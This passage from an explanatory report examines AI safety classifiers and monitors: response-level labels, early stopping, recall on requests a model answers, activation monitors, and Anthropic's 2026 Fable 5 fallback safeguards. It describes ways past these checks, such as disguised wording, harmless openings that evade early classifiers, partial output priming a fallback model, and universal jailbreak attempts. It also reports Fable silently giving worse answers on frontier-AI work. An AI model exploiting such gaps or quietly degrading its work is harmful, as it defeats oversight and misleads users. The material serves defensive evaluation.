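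The system is also slower and uses more tokens than a single call without written reasoning. On test sets, it took 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens per exchange, compared with 1.12 seconds and 690 tokens for the single call. Real prompts can be much longer. The system makes five calls per exchange, two by each of its two analysts and one by its judge. If each call read an exchange of average length from Anthropic's 2025 sample, about 19,900 tokens, the system would process nearly 100,000 tokens without caching. Thota and colleagues recommend it as a second stage for uncertain or high-risk exchanges. It runs only after the model has finished its response, so it can't stop a harmful answer partway through.

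### When the labels disagree

In one example from Hu and colleagues' data, a label for the whole exchange would differ from a label for added content. A user wrote a sentence about armor-piercing ammunition tearing through a test vehicle, and the model returned it with one extra comma. Annotators rated both texts 1 for violence, so the response is harmful by the paper's definition. A label for the whole exchange would presumably also be 1, but a label for added content would be 0, because a comma adds no harm.

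The disagreement has larger consequences when the text is dangerous. Take again the poison recipe that lacks a step, which one model translates faithfully into German and another completes as it translates. The measures would probably come out as follows:

| Measure | Faithful translation | Translation with the missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the whole exchange | Harmful | Harmful |
| Change in severity | None | None |
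| Actionable | Yes | Yes |
| Groundedness | 5 | Slightly below 5 |
| Label for added harmful content | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row clearly separates the two responses, which affects what a classifier learns. Suppose a classifier trained on whole-exchange labels scores each translation 0.95. Under the error formula used for Anthropic's classifiers, its error on each is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so further training would change it very little. With labels for added content, the error on the faithful translation becomes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, while the error on the other stays at 0.05. To reduce the total error, the classifier has to distinguish the two responses, which differ only in the extra step.

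Neither Akrout and colleagues nor Thota and colleagues trained a detector on labels of this kind. Chu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues didn't produce such labels either, though a harmful response with low groundedness would be a reasonable candidate for one.

The labels would be difficult to collect by hand, because an annotator would need to know enough chemistry to notice that the German version contains a step missing from the English one. A developer could instead create the examples in pairs, deleting a step from a complete text to make the prompt, then using translations of the shortened and complete texts as the two responses. The developer would already know the correct labels, because only the translation of the complete text would add a step to the prompt.

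A classifier trained on such pairs might learn to flag any translation that is longer than the original. To prevent this, the training data would also need translations with harmless additions, such as a note explaining a unit of measurement. It would also need translations in which the model changed one quantity without lengthening the text.

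## 2026: what reading the response gains over reading the prompt

Without labels for added content, researchers can still measure how much better a classifier predicts a harmful exchange when it reads the response as well as the prompt. Mishra and colleagues built a large set of exchanges to measure this. They call the outcome interaction safety, because whether an exchange turns out harmful depends on the model as well as the prompt.

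### One set of prompts, seven models

The researchers gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Dropping 56 unclear cases left 41,944 exchanges, of which 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

Each prompt also had a label, benign or malicious, from the public dataset it came from. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of exchanges, close to the highest possible agreement of about 50.7%. About 53% of the prompts were malicious and under 4% of the responses were harmful, so at least 49% of exchanges had to combine a malicious prompt with a safe response. Agreement was low mostly because harmful responses were rare.

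Working backward from the same figure gives only about 35 to 60 harmful responses, out of 1,535, that followed a prompt labeled benign. These would be the clearest cases of added harm. The judge may have missed others, since a harmless question carries no malicious intent for the response to comply with.

The word "malicious" also covers two different kinds of prompt. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 2,658 (84%) came from collections of prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its developer's instructions. The other 520 came from AdvBench, the set of plainly harmful requests. A model can fall for an injection without writing anything dangerous, so the gap between the labels partly reflects this difference in definition.

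The differences between models are better evidence that prompt labels aren't enough. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18 of them, and exactly one did so for 159. A prompt-only classifier that flagged exactly those 509 prompts would catch every harmful response, but it would also flag about 2,000 safe ones, for a precision of 43%. To improve precision without missing any harmful responses, a classifier would need either the model's identity or its response as input. The task is easier for a developer who runs a single model, because a prompt-only classifier could learn which prompts that model tends to answer harmfully.

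### What the response adds to the score

Mishra and colleagues compare classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. They draw the curve by lowering the threshold from flagging only the highest-scoring exchange to flagging all of them, and plotting precision against recall at each step. The area is roughly the average of the precision at each point where the classifier catches another harmful exchange.

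Suppose two of ten exchanges are harmful, and a classifier ranks them first and fourth. Its precision is 1/1 at the first harmful exchange and 2/4 at the second, so the area is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. In a large test set, a random ranking scores about the same as the share of harmful exchanges, which was 0.036 here.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five existing classifiers on their exchanges and tested them on 6,998 others. The table gives each classifier's area under the curve before and after fine-tuning.

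| Classifier | As released, prompt only | As released, with response | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 injection detector | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

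The response adds less than Llama Guard 3's rise from 0.052 to 0.885 suggests. All five classifiers were trained on prompts and responses together, and the researchers withheld the response for the prompt-only test. Llama Guard 3 apparently depended on it. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the same prompts, so the prompts contained much more information than Llama Guard 3 used. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better still, but Mishra and colleagues didn't train one.

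The other four gained between 0.19 and 0.31 from reading the response, which is probably a fairer indication of its value. Their precision also rose, from below 50% with the prompt alone to between 58% and 64% with the response.

Even the best result is not nearly accurate enough for a product. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 caught 87.6% of harmful exchanges with a precision of 74.9%, which implies that it flagged about 1.1% of the safe ones. That is roughly ten times the false-alarm rate that Anthropic's thresholds usually allow.

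Some of the 0.885 may also come from learning Gemini's labeling patterns, since Gemini labeled both the training and test data. Two people checked 1,050 of the exchanges, and each agreed with Gemini on more than 92% of them, but mostly on safe responses. The reported rates imply that one person agreed with 138 of Gemini's 163 harmful labels and the other with only 94.

### Deciding before the response is finished

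To find out how early a classifier could decide, Mishra and colleagues gave the fine-tuned classifiers the first 10% of each response, then 20%, and so on. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the scores they got with the whole response. Llama Guard 3, for example, scored about 0.78 with the first 30% and 0.885 with the whole response.

For the other four classifiers, much of that score came from the prompt. They reached 55% to 72% of their full scores from the prompt alone. Llama Guard 3 reached only 6%, so its result is the strongest evidence that the opening of a response is informative.

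The opening of a response may be informative partly because it shows whether the model is refusing. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used training sets label almost every refusal harmless, so classifiers trained on them may partly be recognizing the wording of refusals.

Stopping at 30% would save 70% of the computation for each blocked response, but few responses are blocked. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 flagged about 4% of the test exchanges. If it had flagged the same ones at the 30% mark, and their responses were of average length, the saving would have been about 3% of all generation. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system, the saving would be less than 0.04%. The classifier's own computation could easily exceed that saving, especially since Llama Guard 3 is at least as large as four of the seven models in the study.

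The main benefit of stopping early is that the user sees less of a harmful response. The model generates more text than it would behind a filter that rejects suspicious prompts, because it starts answering requests the filter would have refused. But users whose harmless requests look suspicious can get answers.

A working system would face problems that this test avoids. The length of a response isn't known until it ends, so the system can't check when the response is 30% complete and has to check after a fixed number of tokens instead. Each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues never ran such a system from start to finish, so they don't report how many safe responses it would interrupt or how much harmful text users would see before it stopped a response.

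### Harm that comes late

A score based on the first third of a response can't account for harm the model hasn't written yet. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could ask for a harmless introduction to get past an early check. Their exchanges are also all single-turn, so they don't show what happens when harm builds up over a conversation. A system that keeps checking until the end can still catch late harm, but the model will have generated more text by then, and the user may already have read some of it.

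Late harm can also occur without an attacker. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, a model answers a harmless question about pesticide toxicity with several ordinary paragraphs and then a synthesis route. To train HaloGuard on such cases, they marked where the harm begins in each unsafe response. Tokens before that point count as safe and later ones as unsafe. If a response starts out safe, mistakes within 16 tokens of the change count three to five times as much as others.

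HaloGuard stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches a more gradual change. It still missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. It reads only about 2,000 tokens at a time and checks just the beginning and end of longer responses, so it could miss harm in the middle of a very long one.

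Training a classifier to judge unfinished text seems to help it decide early. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks responses sentence by sentence. Averaged over five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe responses. If most unsafe responses in a benchmark are harmful from the start, as they were in HaloGuard's first training set, flagging them quickly is weak evidence that a classifier can detect harm that appears later.

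### Recall on the requests a model answers

Developers usually measure a prompt classifier's recall on a fixed set of harmful requests. The model would have refused some of those requests anyway, so catching them adds little protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures recall separately on the requests a model answers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all asking for the same thing. Gemma-4-31B received each version eight times, and a version counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

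The classifiers, by contrast, flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The table gives their recall on the requests Gemma refused and on those it answered.

| Prompt classifier | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Direct, refused | Direct, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% |
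| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% |

Llama Guard 3 missed about 95% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered and about two thirds of the direct ones.

Ordinary recall can hide these misses. If a model answers a share *a* of harmful requests,

recall = *a* × (recall on answered requests) + (1 − *a*) × (recall on refused requests).

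Gemma answered 11% of the direct requests, so Llama Guard 3's overall recall was 0.11 × 0.35 + 0.89 × 0.83, or about 78%. Nearly all of that comes from requests that Gemma refused. The share of harmful requests that get past both the model and the classifier is

*a* × (1 − recall on answered requests).

For Llama Guard 3, this is about 7% of the direct requests and 50% of the indirect ones. Better recall on refused requests wouldn't change either figure.

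Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Indirect requests may be mild enough that the model is right to answer them, so Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Recall on answered requests depends on both the classifier and the model, so a developer has to measure it again after changing the model. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, the model answered 482 of the indirect requests. Requests that a model refuses still matter somewhat, because a jailbreak might get it to answer them later.

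Pairing classifiers did not improve on gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which missed 153 of the 344 requests. Karne blocked a request if either classifier in a pair flagged it, and the best pair missed 163. The pairs missed more because each classifier needed a higher threshold to keep their combined false alarms at 1%.

Retraining helped much more. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of some of the harmful requests, and its recall on other indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data was harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three styles to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, while recall fell to 89%. However, the retrained classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless requests containing alarming words, up from 0.4% before retraining.

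Lenin and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved HaloGuard's false positive rate but lowered its recall by 17 points, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A model that refuses a request has, in effect, classified it as harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use this to test monitors that read the model's activations. (Abhishek Mishra, the first author, is a different person from Ram Vikas Mishra, who led the study of seven models.)

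The researchers tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of which earlier researchers had reworded to make them harder to classify. For a fair comparison, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The typical model refused 4.5% of these.

The paper gives particular attention to Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Latent Guard can read the activations at the end of the user's request or at the last token before the reply. The table gives the median over the 15 models.

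| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Small classifier using only the text | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt | 39.5% |

When it read the activations just before the reply, Latent Guard beat the model's own refusals in 12 of the 15 models, with a median per-model gain of 7.4 percentage points (the difference between the medians in the table is larger). But activations at that point also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. To see whether Latent Guard was picking up the request itself or the coming refusal, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depended only on the request couldn't match both models' decisions. Scores taken just before the reply tended to follow each model's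 own decision, while scores taken at the end of the request mostly didn't.

A monitor that tracks the model's own decision to refuse or answer is a poor independent check, because it is likely to miss the same harmful requests that the model misses. At its better position, Latent Guard caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the typical model refused but 18% of those it answered, and Karne found the same pattern.

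The 18% is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for a fixed list of phrases. In a check of 135 replies that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others refused in different words or gave a sanitized answer. Some of the monitor's gain therefore came from recognizing refusals that the phrase list had missed.

All the monitors in these two studies classified the request before the model replied, even Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which can also classify responses. The results therefore can't show how well a response classifier would do, or a probe like Anthropic's that scores the response as the model writes it. An answer may state plainly what an indirect request only implied, which would make it easier to classify than the prompt. But a response classifier might also depend on blunt wording, as the prompt classifiers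 did.

Karne's requests could help settle this. A developer could send them to the model it wants to protect, keep the harmful answers, and measure the classifier's recall on those exchanges. Harmful answers from an uncensored model would be easier to collect, but they might not resemble those the protected model gives despite its safety training.

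## June to December 2026: flagged requests passed to a less capable model

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked the exchanges they flagged. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, in most cases a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this fallback. Vetted organizations could use the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

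Fallback allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 before its classifiers were precise. Anthropic's launch post says that the company accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The January 2026 classifiers concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's covered most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as offensive cybersecurity and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one).

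### From the flag to the answer

Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1, the version from September 2026, to summarize a web page about a dangerous virus. The request goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a support article, this includes memory, files and search results, so the web page can cause a flag even though the user didn't write it.
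2. If a classifier flags the request before Fable answers, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered.
3. Otherwise Fable starts writing, and a classifier can still stop it partway through.
4. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another flag, because the text that caused the first one is still in the conversation.

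Opus has its own classifiers, so it may not answer either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity system with the same two stages as the January system, in which a probe escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated red-teamers generated. In describing this training, Anthropic doesn't mention labels for what the model added.

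The fallback model depends on the request's subject and the model the user chose. The table combines information from the launch documents, the support article on Fable, and Anthropic's similar article, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Building frontier language models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, after a change on June 11 | Opus 4.8 |
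| Fable 5 and 5.1 in September | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers like Fable's because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late November, still lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

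Developers whose software calls the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves.

### Whether the prompt or the response caused the flag

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's cyber classifiers look for both harmful requests and harmful output. But a developer who receives a flag can't tell for certain which of them caused it. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the API returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio", a general explanation, and any text that Fable wrote before the block.

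If the block came before any output, the prompt probably caused it. If it came partway through a response, Fable might have written something dangerous, or the prompt might already have scored just below the threshold, so that a few harmless sentences on the same subject were enough to cross it. Developers therefore can't use these flags to count how often Fable adds harmful content.

When a flag comes partway through a response, the API keeps what Fable has written, and if the developer has turned on automatic fallback, Opus continues from there. Users with harmless requests therefore don't lose the partial answer. But the combined answer can be more harmful than one Opus could write alone. If the difficult part of a procedure comes first, Fable may have written it before the flag, leaving Opus only the easy part.

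The partial text could also make Opus more likely to comply, as a compliant opening did with Llama 2 in Phute and colleagues' tests. Anthropic doesn't normally let developers write the start of Opus 4.8's answer, but Bricken and colleagues describe an exception for text that Fable wrote before a block. Opus's own safeguards may catch the continuation, so this is only a possible weakness.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

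Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until it can limit access to people it trusts |
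| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, to catch more harmful requests from people trying to misuse a model this capable.

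A wide margin also reduces the damage from minor jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers the score of a request to write an exploit from 0.9 to 0.6. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.4. If the same disguise lowers the score of a request for a routine scan from 0.5 to 0.2, that request gets past the lower threshold, but the attacker gains only a scan. A stronger disguise could still get the exploit request through.

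Fallback makes a wide margin more affordable. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, and *c* the cost to a harmless user of a flag. Let *H* be the harm if Fable answers a harmful request, and *h* the harm if the fallback model answers it. A flag does more good than damage when

*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H* − *h*).

Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm, and a harmful answer from Fable does 999. With refusals, *h* is zero, so the developer should flag any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Now suppose fallback reduces the harm from flagging a harmless request to 0.1, but the weaker model can do about half as much harm as Fable, so *H* − *h* is 500. The threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000, so the developer should flag more requests, even though each correct flag prevents only about half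 as much harm.

If the weaker model could do as much damage as Fable, *H* − *h* would be zero and no flag would be worth its drawbacks. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows that fallback is worthwhile only if the two models really differ in dangerous capabilities.

### How often Fable fell back

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of queries flagged could be much lower, because one session can contain many queries. If every session had ten queries, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of queries. With fifty queries per session, it would be about 0.1%.

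The January system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so Fable's classifiers may have flagged queries several times as often. A higher rate would be unsurprising because they covered far more subjects. But Anthropic gave only an upper limit for the rate of Fable's classifiers, and the real rate could have been well below it.

People who work in the affected fields probably saw far more flags than the average user. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Some observers suspected that the classifiers were judging users' earlier conversations as well as their current prompts. Anthropic's support article partly supports this, because the classifiers do read memory. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) thought the safeguards triggered often enough to explain the API's new features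 for handling them.

Independent benchmarks give some idea of how much the classifiers reduce Fable's performance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fallback alone is unlikely to explain this drop, since the much older Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the same test. More likely, blocked questions counted as wrong. If so, and if Fable would have done equally well on the blocked questions as on the rest, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the test.

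Fallback worked better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. If every task counted equally, the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that fallback affected about 15% of tasks. The gap of about five points is only a rough measure of what users lost, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

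### Complaints and revisions

The most controversial safeguard applied to building large AI models. IlSoftware.it reports that when Fable detected this work, it silently gave worse answers instead of switching models. Users couldn't tell this was happening, and outside researchers couldn't measure the model fairly. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who believed that concentrating these capabilities would slow scientific progress.

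Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. According to the June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this safeguard now triggers fallback to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. The change let users see when the classifier had triggered, so they could recognize and report its mistakes, but it didn't make the classifier more accurate.

The next revision followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine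 coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked outside experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

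Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity. It can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic still blocks it from looking for them in compiled programs, which is how companies usually distribute software. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the classifiers use the contents of the prompt as a clue to who is asking. The clue is imperfect because anyone can download the source code of an open-source program.

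Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, even though the company chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. This is possible if the classifier has become better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. The claim also depends on Anthropic's definition of false positives, which covers only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A flag on an authorized penetration tester's request therefore isn't a false positive, even though the tester is doing nothing wrong.

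### What Anthropic published about missed requests

Users complain about false alarms, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Evidence about missed requests therefore has to come mostly from tests and monitoring.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new biology classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were for harmful requests, and the new one causes 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all 100 harmful requests or only 50. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how often it fails to.

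Anthropic published more about cybersecurity:

- An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks.
- A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief period of testing.
- Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of recall on harmful cyber requests.

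The first and last results are for fixed sets of requests, so they are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. A test on which the classifiers get a perfect score also can't show whether the next version is better. The bounty is more informative, but 1,000 hours is less than a third of the time participants spent on the February 2025 challenge, which produced a universal jailbreak. The institute's partial success in a short time is probably the best reason to expect that a determined group could find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks preventing all of them is likely impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

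Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default so it can look for attacks spread over many requests. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time could miss these attacks.

Anthropic also changed its billing to discourage attackers. At launch, it didn't charge for prompts that it blocked before any output, so an attacker could test one wording after another for free. By September, it was charging for these blocks in biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. The charge is a weak deterrent by itself, because 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost only $100 at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens. Harmless users also pay when the classifier blocks their prompts by mistake.

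### What the weaker model can still add

If the classifiers flag a request before Fable answers, the user gets no more help than the fallback model can give. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, but this holds only for requests that the classifiers catch.

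Fallback therefore limits the extra help that Fable would give beyond the weaker model, which is different from added harmful content. Consider three requests that Fable's classifiers flag:

| Request | Harmful content that Fable would add | Effect of fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful translation of a dangerous text | None | Little, since Opus can probably translate it too |
| A vague question that draws a procedure Opus also knows | The whole procedure | Little, unless Opus or its classifiers refuse |
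| A research problem that only Fable can solve | The solution | Large |

In the first case, the classifier's failure to compare the prompt with the response matters less with fallback, because the user still gets a translation if Opus's safeguards allow it. In the second case, Opus's response adds as much harm as Fable's would have. Fallback is most useful in the third case, where the danger comes from an ability that the weaker model lacks.

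The Amazon incident resembles the second case. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work if its safeguards allowed it. Anthropic argues that the incident exposed no dangerous ability unique to Fable. If so, the classifier added little protection against this technique while causing more false alarms in routine coding, though it might also catch more serious attacks.

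Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity also makes this comparison, giving a jailbreak the lowest rating if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before anyone else could, but the same answer, word for word, would add nothing today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

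The scale and the fallback both depend on a baseline that changes. As other developers release stronger models, attackers can get more of Fable's abilities elsewhere, so sending a request to Opus prevents less harm. The fallback model also has to be weak enough. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity after releasing Opus 5, probably because Opus 5 is already good at writing exploits. In a test on Firefox, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic keeps the same fallback model while Fable improves, harmless users lose more from each false alarm.
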